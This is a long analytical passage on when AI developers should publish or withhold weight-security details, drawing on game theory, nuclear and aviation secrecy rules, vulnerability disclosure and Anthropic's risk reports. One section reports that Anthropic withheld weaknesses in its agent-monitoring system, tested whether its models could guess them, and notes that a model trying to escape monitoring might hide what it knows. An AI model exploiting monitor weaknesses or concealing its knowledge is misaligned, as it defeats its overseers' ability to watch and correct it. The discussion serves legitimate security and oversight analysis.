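If the attacker already knows the defender's type, and honesty costs no more than the alternatives, the defender should tell the truth, because a strong defence can deter an attacker only if the attacker knows about it. When the attacker is unsure of the defender's type, Zhuang and colleagues found cases in which a defender does strictly better by hiding or lying, even though telling the truth is cheaper. The owner of a valuable target may gain by looking like the owner of a less valuable one.

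Secrecy or deception benefits the defender for one round at most if the attacker discovers each round's defences at the start of the next. It can help for longer if the defences stay hidden. Zhuang and colleagues obtained these results from numerical examples because the full model was too complicated to solve. The examples show that secrecy is sometimes the best choice, but not that it usually is.

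A developer that has just trained an unusually dangerous model has a valuable target to defend, and its security spending can reveal this. A sudden doubling of the guards at one site, for example, suggests that something important has arrived. Zhuang and colleagues describe a model by Robert Powell in which the defender spends without regard to how vulnerable each target is, so that the attacker can't work out which ones are weak.

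Lying is harder to justify for a company than for an army, because a false public statement about security would mislead regulators and customers as well as thieves. A decoy file inside the company's own network avoids this problem, because it should fool only people who aren't supposed to be there.

### A rough rule for a single detail

Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, use game theory to study when a government should release information about potential terrorist targets. They conclude that release tends to be worthwhile when terrorists probably know the information already and when it would greatly improve the defence. As a quick test, they suggest asking whether a weakness is easy to observe or find online. Anyone can see that trains carry dangerous chemicals close to the US Capitol, so terrorists learn little from public discussion of it. But if airport swabs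 routinely missed a certain explosive, it would take real research to find out, so the government should keep quiet.

The same reasoning fits in one line. The formula is this reference's own simplification, not a published result:

**Change in expected loss = L[(1 − q)h − fg]**

- L is the loss if a thief gets the weights.
- q is the chance that the attacker already knows the detail.
- h is the rise in the probability of theft if the attacker learns it.
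- f is the chance that publication leads to an improvement in the defence.
- g is the fall in the probability of theft from that improvement.

If the result is positive, publishing adds to the expected loss, so the company should withhold the detail. If it is negative, publishing makes the weights safer. The table applies the rule to two details, using invented numbers.

| | Alarm threshold | Approval procedure |
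|---|---|---|
| q | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| h | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| f | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| g | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Harm, (1 − q)h | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Benefit, fg | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| Change in expected loss | +0.039L | −0.013L |
| Decision | Withhold | Publish |

Few outsiders know the alarm threshold, and knowing it would help a thief a good deal. Outsiders are unlikely to suggest a better one, because the right number depends on the company's own traffic. If a theft would cost $10 billion, publishing the threshold would add $390 million to the expected loss. Publishing would make sense only if the company were at least 98 percent sure that the attacker already knew the threshold.

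The approval procedure describes how two-party control works, the rule that a second person must approve access to the weights. Most serious attackers would expect such a procedure, and experts might notice a weak step in it. Publishing it reduces the expected loss by $130 million, and would still be the better choice if no attacker knew anything about the procedure beforehand. The approvers' names are a separate detail, with a much higher h.

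This second result depends heavily on f, which should be measured against the best private alternative rather than against telling nobody. Suppose the company could show the procedure to a few outside experts in confidence, with a 28 percent chance of producing the same improvement. Publication would then add only 2 percentage points, so f would be 0.02 and the benefit 0.001. That is less than the harm of 0.002, so withholding would be the better choice.

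Shapiro and Siegel think that private sharing works fairly well for a known weakness in a known target, because officials can tell who needs the information. But the owner may not want to pay for the fix. After the attacks of September 2001, the American nuclear regulator revised the list of threats that power plants must be able to defeat. It left out certain weapons because the industry thought that defending against them would cost too much. Shapiro and Siegel argue that in such cases public exposure can create pressure that private advice can't.

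L never affects whether the answer is positive or negative. The more dangerous the model, the more harm a wrong decision does, whether the mistake was publishing or withholding. But the rule covers only theft, and openness has other benefits, such as letting the public hold a company to account. For a model that could do little harm, those benefits may easily outweigh a small extra risk of theft.

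The rule also treats each detail separately. Facts that are harmless alone can be harmful together, so a company should apply the rule to its disclosures as a whole too. All four probabilities are guesses. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* reports that full disclosure of software flaws made attacks spread faster, which is some evidence that h is not zero in that related case.

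### Whom does the secrecy stop?

The value of q depends on the attacker. Suppose a criminal group has a 20 percent chance of already knowing the alarm threshold, and a state intelligence agency has a 90 percent chance. If h is 0.05 for both, publishing the threshold does 0.04 of harm through the criminals and 0.005 through the state. Secrecy is therefore worth eight times as much against the criminals as against the state, and it is worth nothing against an insider who runs the alarm system and already knows the threshold.

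This is awkward because states and insiders are the attackers that worry security experts most. Swire advises anyone facing a determined and competent enemy to assume that the enemy knows every flaw the defender knows. Against weaker attackers, he sees a "practical, albeit limited" benefit in obscurity. Many of them follow a script that someone else wrote and don't know what to do if a step fails.

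That benefit has probably shrunk since 2001. An attacker who gets stuck at step 23 can now ask an AI model what went wrong.

Companies may also underestimate what attackers know. Adam Shostack, criticising Swire's model on the Shostack + Friends Blog, distinguishes three markets for information about security: a public one, a restricted one for official sharing, and an underground one. A company can search the public market and may belong to the restricted one, but it sees little of the underground one, so finding no mention of a flaw is weak evidence that attackers don't know about it.

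Secrecy can still hinder a capable state. A state that could find out a threshold may not know it yet, and it may first have to recruit an employee or break into another system, which takes time and risks exposure. RAND distinguishes standard operations from top-priority ones, and the delay matters more for standard ones. An agency may drop a target that needs an extra year of work, unless that target is one of the few it cares about most.

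Secrecy can also limit what insiders know. The person who runs the alarm may not know who approves access to the weights, and the approvers may not know what threshold triggers the alarm. If the company keeps this knowledge separate, a thief has to corrupt two people instead of one, and either might report the approach.

The q in the formula should therefore be the chance that the attacker knows the detail and that it is still true on the day of the theft. If a state needs six months to learn a threshold that the company changes every month, its information will be out of date. To keep up, the state would need an insider to report every change, and each report would give the company another chance to catch the insider.

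## What have other fields learned about publishing security details?

A company that decides for itself which security details are too dangerous to publish has both good and bad reasons to keep quiet. Nuclear regulators, airport officials and software engineers have dealt with this problem for decades and have written rules for it. The rules depend a good deal on how quickly a defender can fix a weakness and on who can force the defender to fix it.

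### Nuclear plants

The United States has a special category, called Safeguards Information, for the security details of nuclear plants. It is unclassified, but according to a notice in the Federal Register (2005), people must handle it more like classified material than like other sensitive information. The rules apply to anyone who holds it, including private companies.

The regulation, in the eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information*, lists what holders must protect, including a site's full security plan, patrol schedules, passwords, and the size, weapons and arrival times of the forces that would respond to an attack. It also covers any weakness that the operator hasn't yet corrected. Alarm layouts and drawings are covered only if the public can't easily discern what they show.

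The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can add information to the list if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to do significant harm to public safety or national defence by "significantly increasing the likelihood of theft, diversion, or sabotage". Unlike the earlier formula, this test leaves out the chance that publication improves security.

To see Safeguards Information, a person needs a reason to know it, an FBI criminal history check and a background check. Some people are exempt from the checks because of their occupation. Anyone taking part in an NRC legal proceeding, which could include an opponent of the plant, can also ask for access. If the two sides disagree about whether the person needs the information, the official presiding over the case can decide. An outsider can therefore challenge the specifics of a plant's security without making them public.

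Some of the protection also expires. Shipment schedules stop being Safeguards Information ten days after the last shipment in a series. General reports of investigations can be published once the operator has fixed the problem, unless another law prevents it. Details of a corrected weakness need a separate assessment before release, because other plants may have similar systems. StJohn-Green's *Why Nuclear Security Needs Information Security* describes how an operator can fix a flaw and treat the details as no longer sensitive while another site still uses the same equipment.

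The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Security of Nuclear Information* (2015), which advises governments on these decisions, warns against too much secrecy as well as too little. Protecting information more strictly than necessary costs money, can conflict with transparency policies, and leads people to take security labels less seriously. The guidance also notes that information may be impossible to restrict again once it has spread. Too much secrecy is therefore usually easier to correct than too little.

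The guide also recommends sending all requests for sensitive information through one central office. People who want a secret often ask several departments the same question and hope for different answers. An AI company is vulnerable to this tactic if its press office, recruiters and researchers all answer security questions separately.

The IAEA's *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (draft revision, 2025) gives examples of what is usually sensitive and what isn't, though each country decides for itself.

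| Subject | Not sensitive | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | General government policy on nuclear material | Detailed policy on specific security topics |
| Guards | That a guard force exists | How many guards work each shift at a site |
| Location | A general map showing the limits of a site | Drawings of the places that hold nuclear material |
| Missing material | The accuracy of standard laboratory measurements | The alarm limits at a particular site |

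In each row, the general fact is public, while the detail about a particular site is secret. The IAEA notes that governments often publicise their guard forces to reassure the public and perhaps deter attackers. The alarm limits in the last row are secret for the same reason as the egress threshold discussed earlier.

The draft also suggests protecting facts that are harmless alone but would reveal something sensitive in combination. The 2015 guide made the same suggestion, but StJohn-Green argues that the guide never built the idea into its system, which treated information too much like an object in a safe. A thief can copy a secret without removing it, or piece it together from other facts without accessing the original.

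### Airports and the problem of overuse

American transport has a looser category, Sensitive Security Information. Congress laid the basis for it in 1974, after a series of hijackings and bombs on aircraft. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Pseudo-Classification of Executive Branch Documents* (2014), the original rule covered information such as hijacker profiles, baggage screening and airport security plans. A 1997 version had wide coverage on the grounds that criminals collect minor details in the hope of "accumulating a larger picture of the entire security program".

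The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over the category after the attacks of September 2001. Under *49 CFR Part 1520*, TSA can protect information if it determines that disclosure would "be detrimental to the security of transportation". This test is broader than the nuclear one, which requires a significant increase in the likelihood of theft or sabotage, because disclosing almost any fact about an airport could be slightly detrimental to its security. People need a reason to know the information but not a security clearance, and the penalties for disclosing it are civil, not criminal.

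In 2005 Congress's audit office found that TSA had no guidance on what belonged in the category or who could put it there, and no systematic way of removing anything. Congress then required TSA to release information more than three years old on request, unless the Secretary of Homeland Security decided in writing that it should stay protected.

The House committee, in a report signed by its leaders from both parties, found that TSA had labelled some information as sensitive to avoid releasing it. TSA had also repeatedly released information against the advice of its own specialist office without adequately documenting why. The committee said TSA had improved significantly after the investigation began.

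Complaints continued in January 2015, when John Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, objected to TSA's redactions in an audit of computer security at New York's John F. Kennedy airport. The Washington Times (2015) quoted him as saying that "over-classification is the enemy of good government". He feared that officials were using redactions to hide criticism.

Inspector General Roth objected again in December 2016, in DHS OIG's *Summary Report on Audits of Security Controls for TSA Information Technology Systems*. TSA had redacted facts that earlier reports had already made public, including the condition of equipment in 12 server rooms at Dallas/Fort Worth airport. Roth wrote that none of the redactions would make anyone safer. He had to publish on time, so he released the report with the redactions and a formal appeal against them.

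TSA's redactions are hard to explain as protection against aggregation, which might have been its one reasonable argument. The report summarised audits of nine airports, and a summary can help an attacker even if every fact in it is already public. But TSA hid the number of problems at four airports and left similar figures for the other five on the same pages. This may even have created an attention hazard, since a reader could see which airports TSA had singled out.

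An AI company that redacts its own security documents has at least as much freedom as TSA had, and it has no inspector general. A company could copy a simple safeguard from the nuclear rule, which requires the first page of a protected document to name the person who decided to protect it and give the date of the decision.

### Software flaws and their deadlines

A flaw in a program usually exists in every copy of it. If the person who finds the flaw tells everyone, attackers may use it before the maker can fix it. If the finder tells only the maker, customers don't know they are at risk, and the maker may put off the work for years. In Swire's model, this is the difficult case in which disclosure greatly helps both attackers and defenders.

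In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the people who can fix a flaw learn about it before the public does. The finder first reports the flaw privately to the product's maker. The maker confirms it and writes a patch, and a coordinator may warn other companies whose products share the flaw. Then the finder and the maker publish, ideally when the patch is ready. If the maker does nothing, the finder publishes after a set deadline.

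In 2000, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, began giving software makers 45 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, chose 90 days. In 2021 it began waiting another 30 days to publish technical details if the maker produced a patch in time, so that customers could install it. When attackers are already using a flaw, Project Zero gives the maker only seven days. Secrecy is less useful in that case because attackers already know about the flaw.

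In 2025 Project Zero also began a trial in which it announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire. It withheld the technical details. This lets the public see whether a maker is slow to fix a flaw without telling attackers where to look.

### Does disclosure make people safer?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) tested whether vendors fix flaws faster when the flaws are public. It used records from CERT and the security website SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public. At any given moment, a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public.

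That is a large effect. If a maker has a 1 percent chance of finishing a patch each day, the average wait is 100 days, and raising that chance to 2.5 percent cuts the wait to 40 days. The flaws made public weren't chosen at random, so some of the difference may come from the kind of flaw that becomes public. Still, makers have a financial reason to respond. Telang and Wattal (2007) found that a software company's share price fell by about 0.6 percent on average when someone announced a flaw in its products, and by more if there was no patch.

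The evidence on attacks is less encouraging. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used honeypots, decoy computers that record attempts to break in, to compare attacks on flaws that were secret, public or patched. Attacks on secret flaws slowly increased until publication, so some attackers were finding them anyway. But when a maker patched a flaw that nobody had published, attacks jumped, probably because attackers studied the patch to learn what was wrong, and then declined.

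*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws that their finders published immediately with flaws that they first reported privately. Full disclosure sped up attacks, spread them to more targets, and raised the risk of an early first attack, but it did not change the total volume of attacks. Attackers mostly struck earlier, when fewer defenders had installed a patch.

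Bilge and Dumitraș (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records of files downloaded on 11 million computers for attacks that began before the flaw they exploited was disclosed. They found 18 flaws attacked this way, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to such attacks. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of as much as 100,000.

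That result shows that a small number of attackers can exploit a secret flaw for most of a year, and that many more join them once it is published. Secrecy does nothing to stop the early attackers. For most software, the larger number who come after publication are the bigger problem, but a frontier developer has particular reason to fear the few who exploit the flaw before then.

These studies deal with flaws in products that many people use, where publication can warn thousands of defenders at once. They support private reporting with a deadline for such flaws. None of them measured what happens when a company publishes the design of its own defences, so they provide little evidence about publishing details such as a company's alarm thresholds.

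### Three disputes

In 2003 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Labs, published a paper on master-keyed locks, the kind in which each tenant's key opens one door and the manager's key opens them all. It showed that someone with an ordinary key and access to its lock could produce the master key. Many locksmiths were furious. They argued that building owners couldn't cheaply replace thousands of locks, so the paper would mainly help burglars. Some also said the trade had known about the weakness for years.

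Blaze thought this second point was a reason to publish, because if locksmiths and some criminals already knew, the only people who didn't were the customers who relied on the locks. After the paper appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, a technical magazine, owners could decide whether the convenience of a master key was worth the risk. But nobody could send out a patch, and many owners probably kept the locks they had.

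In August 2008, three students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned to describe weaknesses in Boston's transit cards at DEF CON, a hacker conference. They said they would leave out details needed to ride free. The transit authority wanted more time to examine the problem and sued two days before the talk. A federal judge ordered the students to keep quiet for ten days, so they had to cancel the talk.

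By then the organisers had already given the slides to people at the conference. The authority had also attached the students' confidential report to its public court papers, and the report contained more than the slides did. Ten days later another judge refused to extend the order, finding that the computer crime law the authority relied on probably didn't cover a talk to an audience. The authority later dropped the case, and the students agreed to help it improve the system. The lawsuit drew far more attention to the weaknesses than a conference talk probably would have.

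In 2005, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* accepted a paper by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University that modelled a deliberate poisoning of the American milk supply. Shortly before publication, the Department of Health and Human Services asked the academy to withhold the paper, calling it a road map for terrorists. The academy delayed the paper and met government officials to hear their concerns.

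The academy then published the analysis. Bruce Alberts, its president, argued in an accompanying editorial that the information a terrorist could use was already easy to find, and that the analysis would help the government and the dairy industry protect the public. The department still disagreed. Wein and Liu wanted the government to make voluntary safety guidelines compulsory, which required a public argument because a private warning to the dairies would not have created the same pressure.

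The milk paper comes closest to passing Shapiro and Siegel's test, since its editors believed that the facts were already available and that the defence could improve. The locks are a harder case because the public gained knowledge but no cheap fix. The transit authority reasonably wanted more time, but it asked for it in a public court when the information was already out. A company that finds damaging security details in someone's draft would usually do better to ask privately for a delay.

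### What carries over to model weights

The distinction in nuclear security between general facts and site details applies well to AI, since it matches the earlier one between announcing a control and revealing its settings. A developer can also give each secret a review date. A withheld fact about a closed data centre may soon be harmless, although the developer should first check whether it uses the same design elsewhere.

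Coordinated disclosure applies directly to flaws in the commercial software and chips that developers buy, because a patch can protect every other customer. It applies less well to a gap in one company's own defences, because publishing the gap warns only that company, which could have been told privately.

A patch can't recover stolen model weights or stolen medical records. A hospital that fixes the flaw still protects its future patients, but a thief needs to take a model's weights only once, so a fix that arrives a day late may do nothing to protect that model.

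A deadline is still useful, because without one a company may never fix the gap. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a researcher finds a gap that takes at least 120 days to fix. The chance of a theft through it is 0.05 percent a day while it stays private, and rises to 1 percent a day after publication.

| What happens | Days until the fix | Chance of theft before the fix |
|---|---|---|
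| The researcher publishes after 90 days | 120 | 29% |
| The researcher stays quiet and the company is slow | 400 | 18% |
| The researcher stays quiet and the company is very slow | 1,095 | 42% |
| A regulator privately orders the company to fix it | 120 | 6% |

Publishing at the deadline is worse than staying silent unless the company would otherwise have taken about 690 days or more to act. If the daily risk after publication were higher, that threshold would be higher too. The threat of publication may work even if nobody publishes, but only if the company can finish in time, so a 90-day deadline makes sense for most software but very little sense for a building.

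The last row is far better than the others, but it depends on someone outside the company who can read the details and insist on a repair. The NRC does this for nuclear plants. It licenses them, its inspectors can examine their security plans, and a 2005 law required it to test the guards at each power plant with mock attacks at least once every three years. The law also required a yearly report to Congress with an unclassified version, so the public could learn something about the results without seeing the plans.

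As of December 2026, no regulator is known to license the sites that hold frontier AI weights and routinely send inspectors with security clearances to examine them, although some governments now require developers to disclose parts of their security policies. A researcher who finds a serious gap can tell the company, and perhaps a government agency, but there may be no authority that can order the company to fix it.

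Such a regulator wouldn't remove every conflict of interest. The NRC's list of threats left out weapons that the industry thought too costly to defend against. A regulator that works mostly in private can make such concessions with little public argument, so the nuclear rules on who may challenge a plant's security matter alongside the rules on secrecy.

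## What do AI developers publish about weight security, and what do they withhold?

No regulator routinely inspects the places where developers keep frontier weights, so outsiders know mostly what the developers choose to tell them. Anthropic has described its weight security several times since 2024. A reader can compare these descriptions to see which details the company thinks it can safely publish and how its explanations have changed.

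### From plans to a list of ten controls

The earliest of these descriptions is on Anthropic's web page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024, Anthropic listed 17 groups of security measures that it planned for more capable models, and said it had left out "sensitive security details". Most of the measures would be familiar to people in the security industry. One exception was a plan to install decoys, including fake model weights.

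Announcing that some of its weight files are fake probably does very little harm to Anthropic's security, because the decoys still work as long as nobody outside knows where they are. The announcement may also help, because a thief who knows about the decoys can't be sure that the file they spent a year trying to reach is real.

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), which the company published when it released Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is Anthropic's label for the protections it gives to models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, for example. It isn't the same as SL3 on RAND's scale.

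Anthropic said it had added more than 100 new controls, and described four of them at some length: egress limits, two-party control, a rule that only approved software can run on staff devices, and stricter review of code changes. It summarised other measures "for reasons of space" and because security professionals would already know them.

It also listed six attack vectors:

- compromised employee devices
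- attacks through suppliers
- physical attacks
- compromised cloud systems
- attackers with limited access who widen it
- exfiltration

The first four are ways to gain access, and the last two are later stages of the intrusion described earlier. RAND had already published a list of 38, so a competent thief would learn nothing from Anthropic's six. The public learns little more than that the company has considered the obvious routes.

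The report gives one figure for effort, the 5.2 percent of employees who worked in "security and security-adjacent roles". That is barely within the 5 to 10 percent that Anthropic's standard had anticipated, and a slightly narrower definition of "security-adjacent" could have put it outside the range. The figure is still worth publishing, because it is almost useless to a thief and outsiders could track it from year to year if the company kept reporting it. The weight security appendix that Anthropic published the following February doesn't include it.

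Anthropic was more forthcoming about what it hadn't finished. It called its egress limits preliminary and said it was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. The specific exceptions would be among the most useful details for a thief, but Anthropic said only that it had some, as almost every large company does. That disclosure is important to the public because it means a listed control may not apply everywhere.

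In February 2026 Anthropic began a series of reports on the risks of all its models, which it now publishes every three to six months. Its *Risk Report* (2026) names the same six kinds of attack and describes ten "notable" controls in a sentence or two each. Most of the descriptions confirm that a control exists or outline what it covers. One also gives a setting, the interval after which staff with special access to cloud systems must log in again. A thief with a stolen login would soon discover this interval, and knowing it wouldn't extend the login.

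The entry on egress limits no longer describes them as preliminary. Anthropic may have finished the work, or it may have stopped disclosing how far along it was. An outsider can't tell which, and the same uncertainty arises whenever a caveat disappears between versions.

### What Anthropic took out

In this part of the February report, Anthropic redacted some of the entry on two-party control and all of another appendix, including its title. It gave "public safety considerations" as the reason for both redactions.

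The first redaction is odd because Anthropic had already published a fuller description of two-party control in May 2025. According to that description, an employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission is temporary. The description is still online, so Anthropic is presumably withholding details that it didn't include there.

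A company that redacts a document published twice a year has to check each new redaction against everything it has said before, because a thief will read every version and use the least redacted one. Anthropic also published a separate report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with its own appendix on weight security. Checking becomes harder as the documents accumulate.

The August 2026 report lists the same ten controls, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post by the security blogger at ai.rud.is. This time Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them and didn't say which six.

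This is a better way to redact than Anthropic's approach in February, which showed attackers exactly which control had withheld details and so created a small attention hazard. In August, an attacker who knew only the count faced 210 possible combinations of six controls. The public still learned that more than half of the company's headline protections come with qualifications, which it needed to know, but those qualifications could be anything from minor technicalities to large holes.

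An attacker can compare the two reports, however, so the vaguer redaction in August can't entirely undo the precise one in February.

Anthropic also withheld the details of some weaknesses in the system that monitors its own AI agents. According to ai.rud.is, it wanted to keep them out of search indexes and AI training data. Future models are a concern as well as human thieves, because a model that learned about the weaknesses in training might use them to avoid being monitored.

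The company tested whether this secrecy was useful by asking Mythos 5, an unreleased model called Model 2 and some earlier models to guess the monitoring system's most important weaknesses. None of them mentioned the weaknesses the company had withheld, according to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Companies usually just guess at q, the chance in the earlier formula that the attacker already knows the detail, but this test gives a rough measurement of it.

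The test has limits. A model that works inside the company for months might discover by accident a detail it couldn't guess when asked, and a model trying to escape monitoring would have a reason to hide what it had guessed. But a developer could easily run the same test on people by asking a few outside experts to guess a detail before deciding whether to withhold it.

### The missing incident

The August report also contains an incident that Anthropic redacted completely. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes it as bearing on model alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour matches what its developer intended. The incident apparently has nothing to do with stolen weights.

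The public knows this much because Anthropic asked a Claude model with access to internal messages and documents to review a draft, then published the review. Claude judged the incident among the most informative about alignment. It argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair. It said two others would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it left the incident out. A review by the company's own product is a strange check, as Claude pointed out, and it can't replace an independent one. But the review did give readers a rough idea of what they were missing, which the redaction alone would not have done.

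Thezvi was impressed by how much Anthropic disclosed, but gave a favourable verdict only on the condition that the redacted incidents would not change the picture much. Outside readers cannot see those incidents, so they can do little more than give a similarly conditional verdict.

Anthropic was much more open about failures it had already fixed. In April 2026, for example, it learned that contractors at outside firms had exploited a flaw to access several models, including Mythos Preview. It cut off their access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Nobody took any weights. By August the details were of little use to an attacker, and other developers could check their own suppliers for the same problem. The American nuclear rules treat corrected faults similarly.

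Anthropic disclosed a larger failure in the same report. For eleven months, it had not run its biological weapons filters on its models' conversations with raters hired by outside firms. The gap was open when the company published its February report, but nobody there knew about it. As The Next Web reports, Anthropic later wrote that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A company can disclose or redact only the weaknesses it has found, so even an unredacted security report may leave out the worst one.

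### The rules for redacting

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives four grounds for removing something from a public risk report:

- **Legal compliance**, such as export controls, national security restrictions or contracts.
- **Intellectual property**, including trade secrets and technical details of models and training.
- **Public safety**, for information that "could be exploited to cause harm".
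- **Privacy**, to protect individuals.

The policy's reasons for redaction "include but are not limited to" these four. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief justification, though it warns that this will often be "very high-level". It also says it will aim to keep redactions to a minimum.

The public safety ground for redaction is very broad, looser than the American rule for nuclear plants and even than the transport rule that officials overused. Somebody could exploit almost any fact about a company's defences, so Anthropic's wording would let it justify redacting nearly everything in its weight security appendix. To its credit, Anthropic has published a good deal of the appendix anyway, though the rule didn't require it to.

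Anthropic used a narrower test for removing text from its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025). The company said it had removed text that it expected would "directly increase risks related to misuse", and commercially sensitive text if publishing it would reveal more than the public benefit justified. The test was narrower because the first part required a direct increase in risk and the second weighed the company's interest against the public's. The four grounds in the current policy don't mention that balance, although any outside reviewers Anthropic uses do consider it.

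Commercial secrecy and public safety are separate reasons for withholding security details, and they should be kept separate. A rival who learns a trade secret costs the company money, while a thief who learns an alarm setting may put other people in danger. A company has every right to protect its trade secrets, but it shouldn't expect public credit for doing so.

Developers often have both commercial and security reasons to withhold the same fact, such as a model's size. Anthropic treats size as proprietary because competitors could use it to estimate how the model works and what it costs to run. A thief could also use it to work out how long the weights would take to copy under an egress limit. The February report gives the size only as several terabytes, and Anthropic could honestly have cited either reason for withholding the exact number.

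When both reasons apply, a company will naturally prefer to cite public safety because it sounds more responsible. Embarrassment isn't a listed reason, but readers couldn't tell a redaction made to avoid it from any other. Inspector General Roth had the same worry about TSA's redactions.

Anthropic's justifications for its redactions are too short to help with this. It used almost the same words to justify redacting part of one entry as it did for an entire appendix. Without much risk, it could say whether a redacted passage contains a setting, an exception or an uncorrected weakness, and when it will review the redaction. The policy doesn't require a review date or the name of the person who made the decision.

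The main check at present is Anthropic's promise to show the final, unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version misleads people. This is a real safeguard, but it also creates a risk of leaks. At the earlier rate of 1 percent per person per year, the chance that at least one of 200 readers leaks something within a year is 87 percent. The unredacted report should therefore contain only information whose leak the company could survive, and it presumably leaves out the company's most sensitive settings.

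Anthropic classes a report as "significantly redacted" if someone reading only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the board, the officer in charge of the policy or the trust that helps oversee the company can make that finding. If a significantly redacted report covers a model that can automate AI research to the degree the policy defines, the policy requires an outside review.

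### Saying whom you can't stop

The most uncomfortable thing a developer can publish is a list of the attackers it doesn't claim to stop. Anthropic has done this since before it put ASL-3 into effect. The protections are meant to work against most criminals, activists, corporate spies and ordinary employees. They also cover state-backed groups that use broad, untargeted methods. Three kinds of attacker are out of scope:

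- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new methods of attack or by recruiting an insider
- about ten other groups in the world with comparable resources
- "sophisticated insiders"

The term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. It covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, so even a careless engineer can qualify. The company was therefore excluding everyone whose job gives them such access, rather than just the few expert spies many readers would imagine.

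Until May 2025, the policy's exclusion covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened it that month, shortly before announcing that the ASL-3 protections were in place, and called the change minor. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so ASL-3 is a weaker commitment on this point despite the similar name.

Anthropic's reason for leaving out the strongest attackers has also changed. In the standard it quoted in May 2025, they were out of scope because testing should confirm that the model wouldn't add much to the harm they could already do. In February 2026, Anthropic said that stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". By August, according to ai.rud.is, it was saying that no frontier developer could stop them.

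| | May 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls described | Four at some length, from more than 100 new ones | Ten, briefly | The same ten |
| Signs of incompleteness | Preliminary egress limits, and exceptions still to reduce | A redaction in one named entry | Redacted caveats on six unnamed entries |
| Why the strongest attackers are out of scope | The model should add little to the harm they can do | Anthropic hasn't made the necessary investments | No frontier developer meets the bar |

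The first reason is reassuring, because it means a theft by a state wouldn't matter much. The second and third mean that it might matter a great deal and that the company couldn't promise to prevent it. A reader who looked only at the list of excluded attackers would think almost nothing had changed.

A state probably learns very little from this admission, which doesn't identify a weak control or suggest a method. An intelligence agency has its own view of what it can break into, and RAND had already reported in 2024 that nobody could yet defend against the most capable states. An employee with access to the weights probably learns little either, because they already know what they can reach.

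The admission could still do harm in two ways. First, it could weaken deterrence. An agency unsure whether an operation would work may decide not to risk the embarrassment, and Anthropic has told such an agency that its odds are better than it feared. Second, it could affect the choice of target. If one developer admits that it can't stop states and its rivals say nothing, an agency might start with the one that made the admission. Anthropic reduces this second risk by saying that no frontier developer meets the standard, although it can't inspect its rivals' defences and is presumably judging from general knowledge.

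The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of the harm, again with invented numbers. If there is a 95 percent chance that a state already knows about the limit, and learning it would raise the probability of theft by 2 percentage points, the harm from publishing is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.001. If publication has a 10 percent chance of bringing help that cuts the probability of theft by 5 points, the benefit is 0.005, five times the harm, so the company should publish.

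If Anthropic could get the same help by telling the government privately, publication might add only 1 percentage point to the chance of an improvement. The benefit would fall to 0.0005, and publishing would do more harm than good by the formula. But the net harm would also be 0.0005, or $5 million if a theft would cost $10 billion, compared with $390 million for publishing an alarm threshold in the earlier example.

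The case for admitting the limit rests mainly on RAND's point that outsiders bear the risk without having a say in it, rather than on better security. If a developer trains a model that could help kill large numbers of people, and knows that a determined state could steal it, the public has a strong claim to know this beforehand, and a small increase in risk seems acceptable in return. The same argument would not justify explaining how a state could steal the model, because that would help attackers far more and add little to the public's understanding.

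Anthropic's policy recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4, the RAND security level meant to defend against state-backed groups, before models can replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons or automate AI research to a specified degree. But Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations alone. For itself, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to fund ambitious research into better security.

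Anthropic expects the problem to get worse. According to ai.rud.is, the reasons in the August document include that Anthropic keeps adding computing capacity it has to protect, and that attackers gain from better AI faster than defenders do. Theft also becomes more attractive to competitors as Anthropic blocks easier ways to copy its models' abilities, such as training an imitation on Claude's answers.

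Meanwhile the models have become more valuable. ASL-3 first protected Claude Opus 4 and now protects Model 2, which Anthropic describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and intends to use only internally. Thezvi thinks the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad, and that leaving state attackers out of scope is no longer acceptable. Anthropic may have strengthened its controls a good deal without changing the label, but nobody can measure that from the public descriptions.

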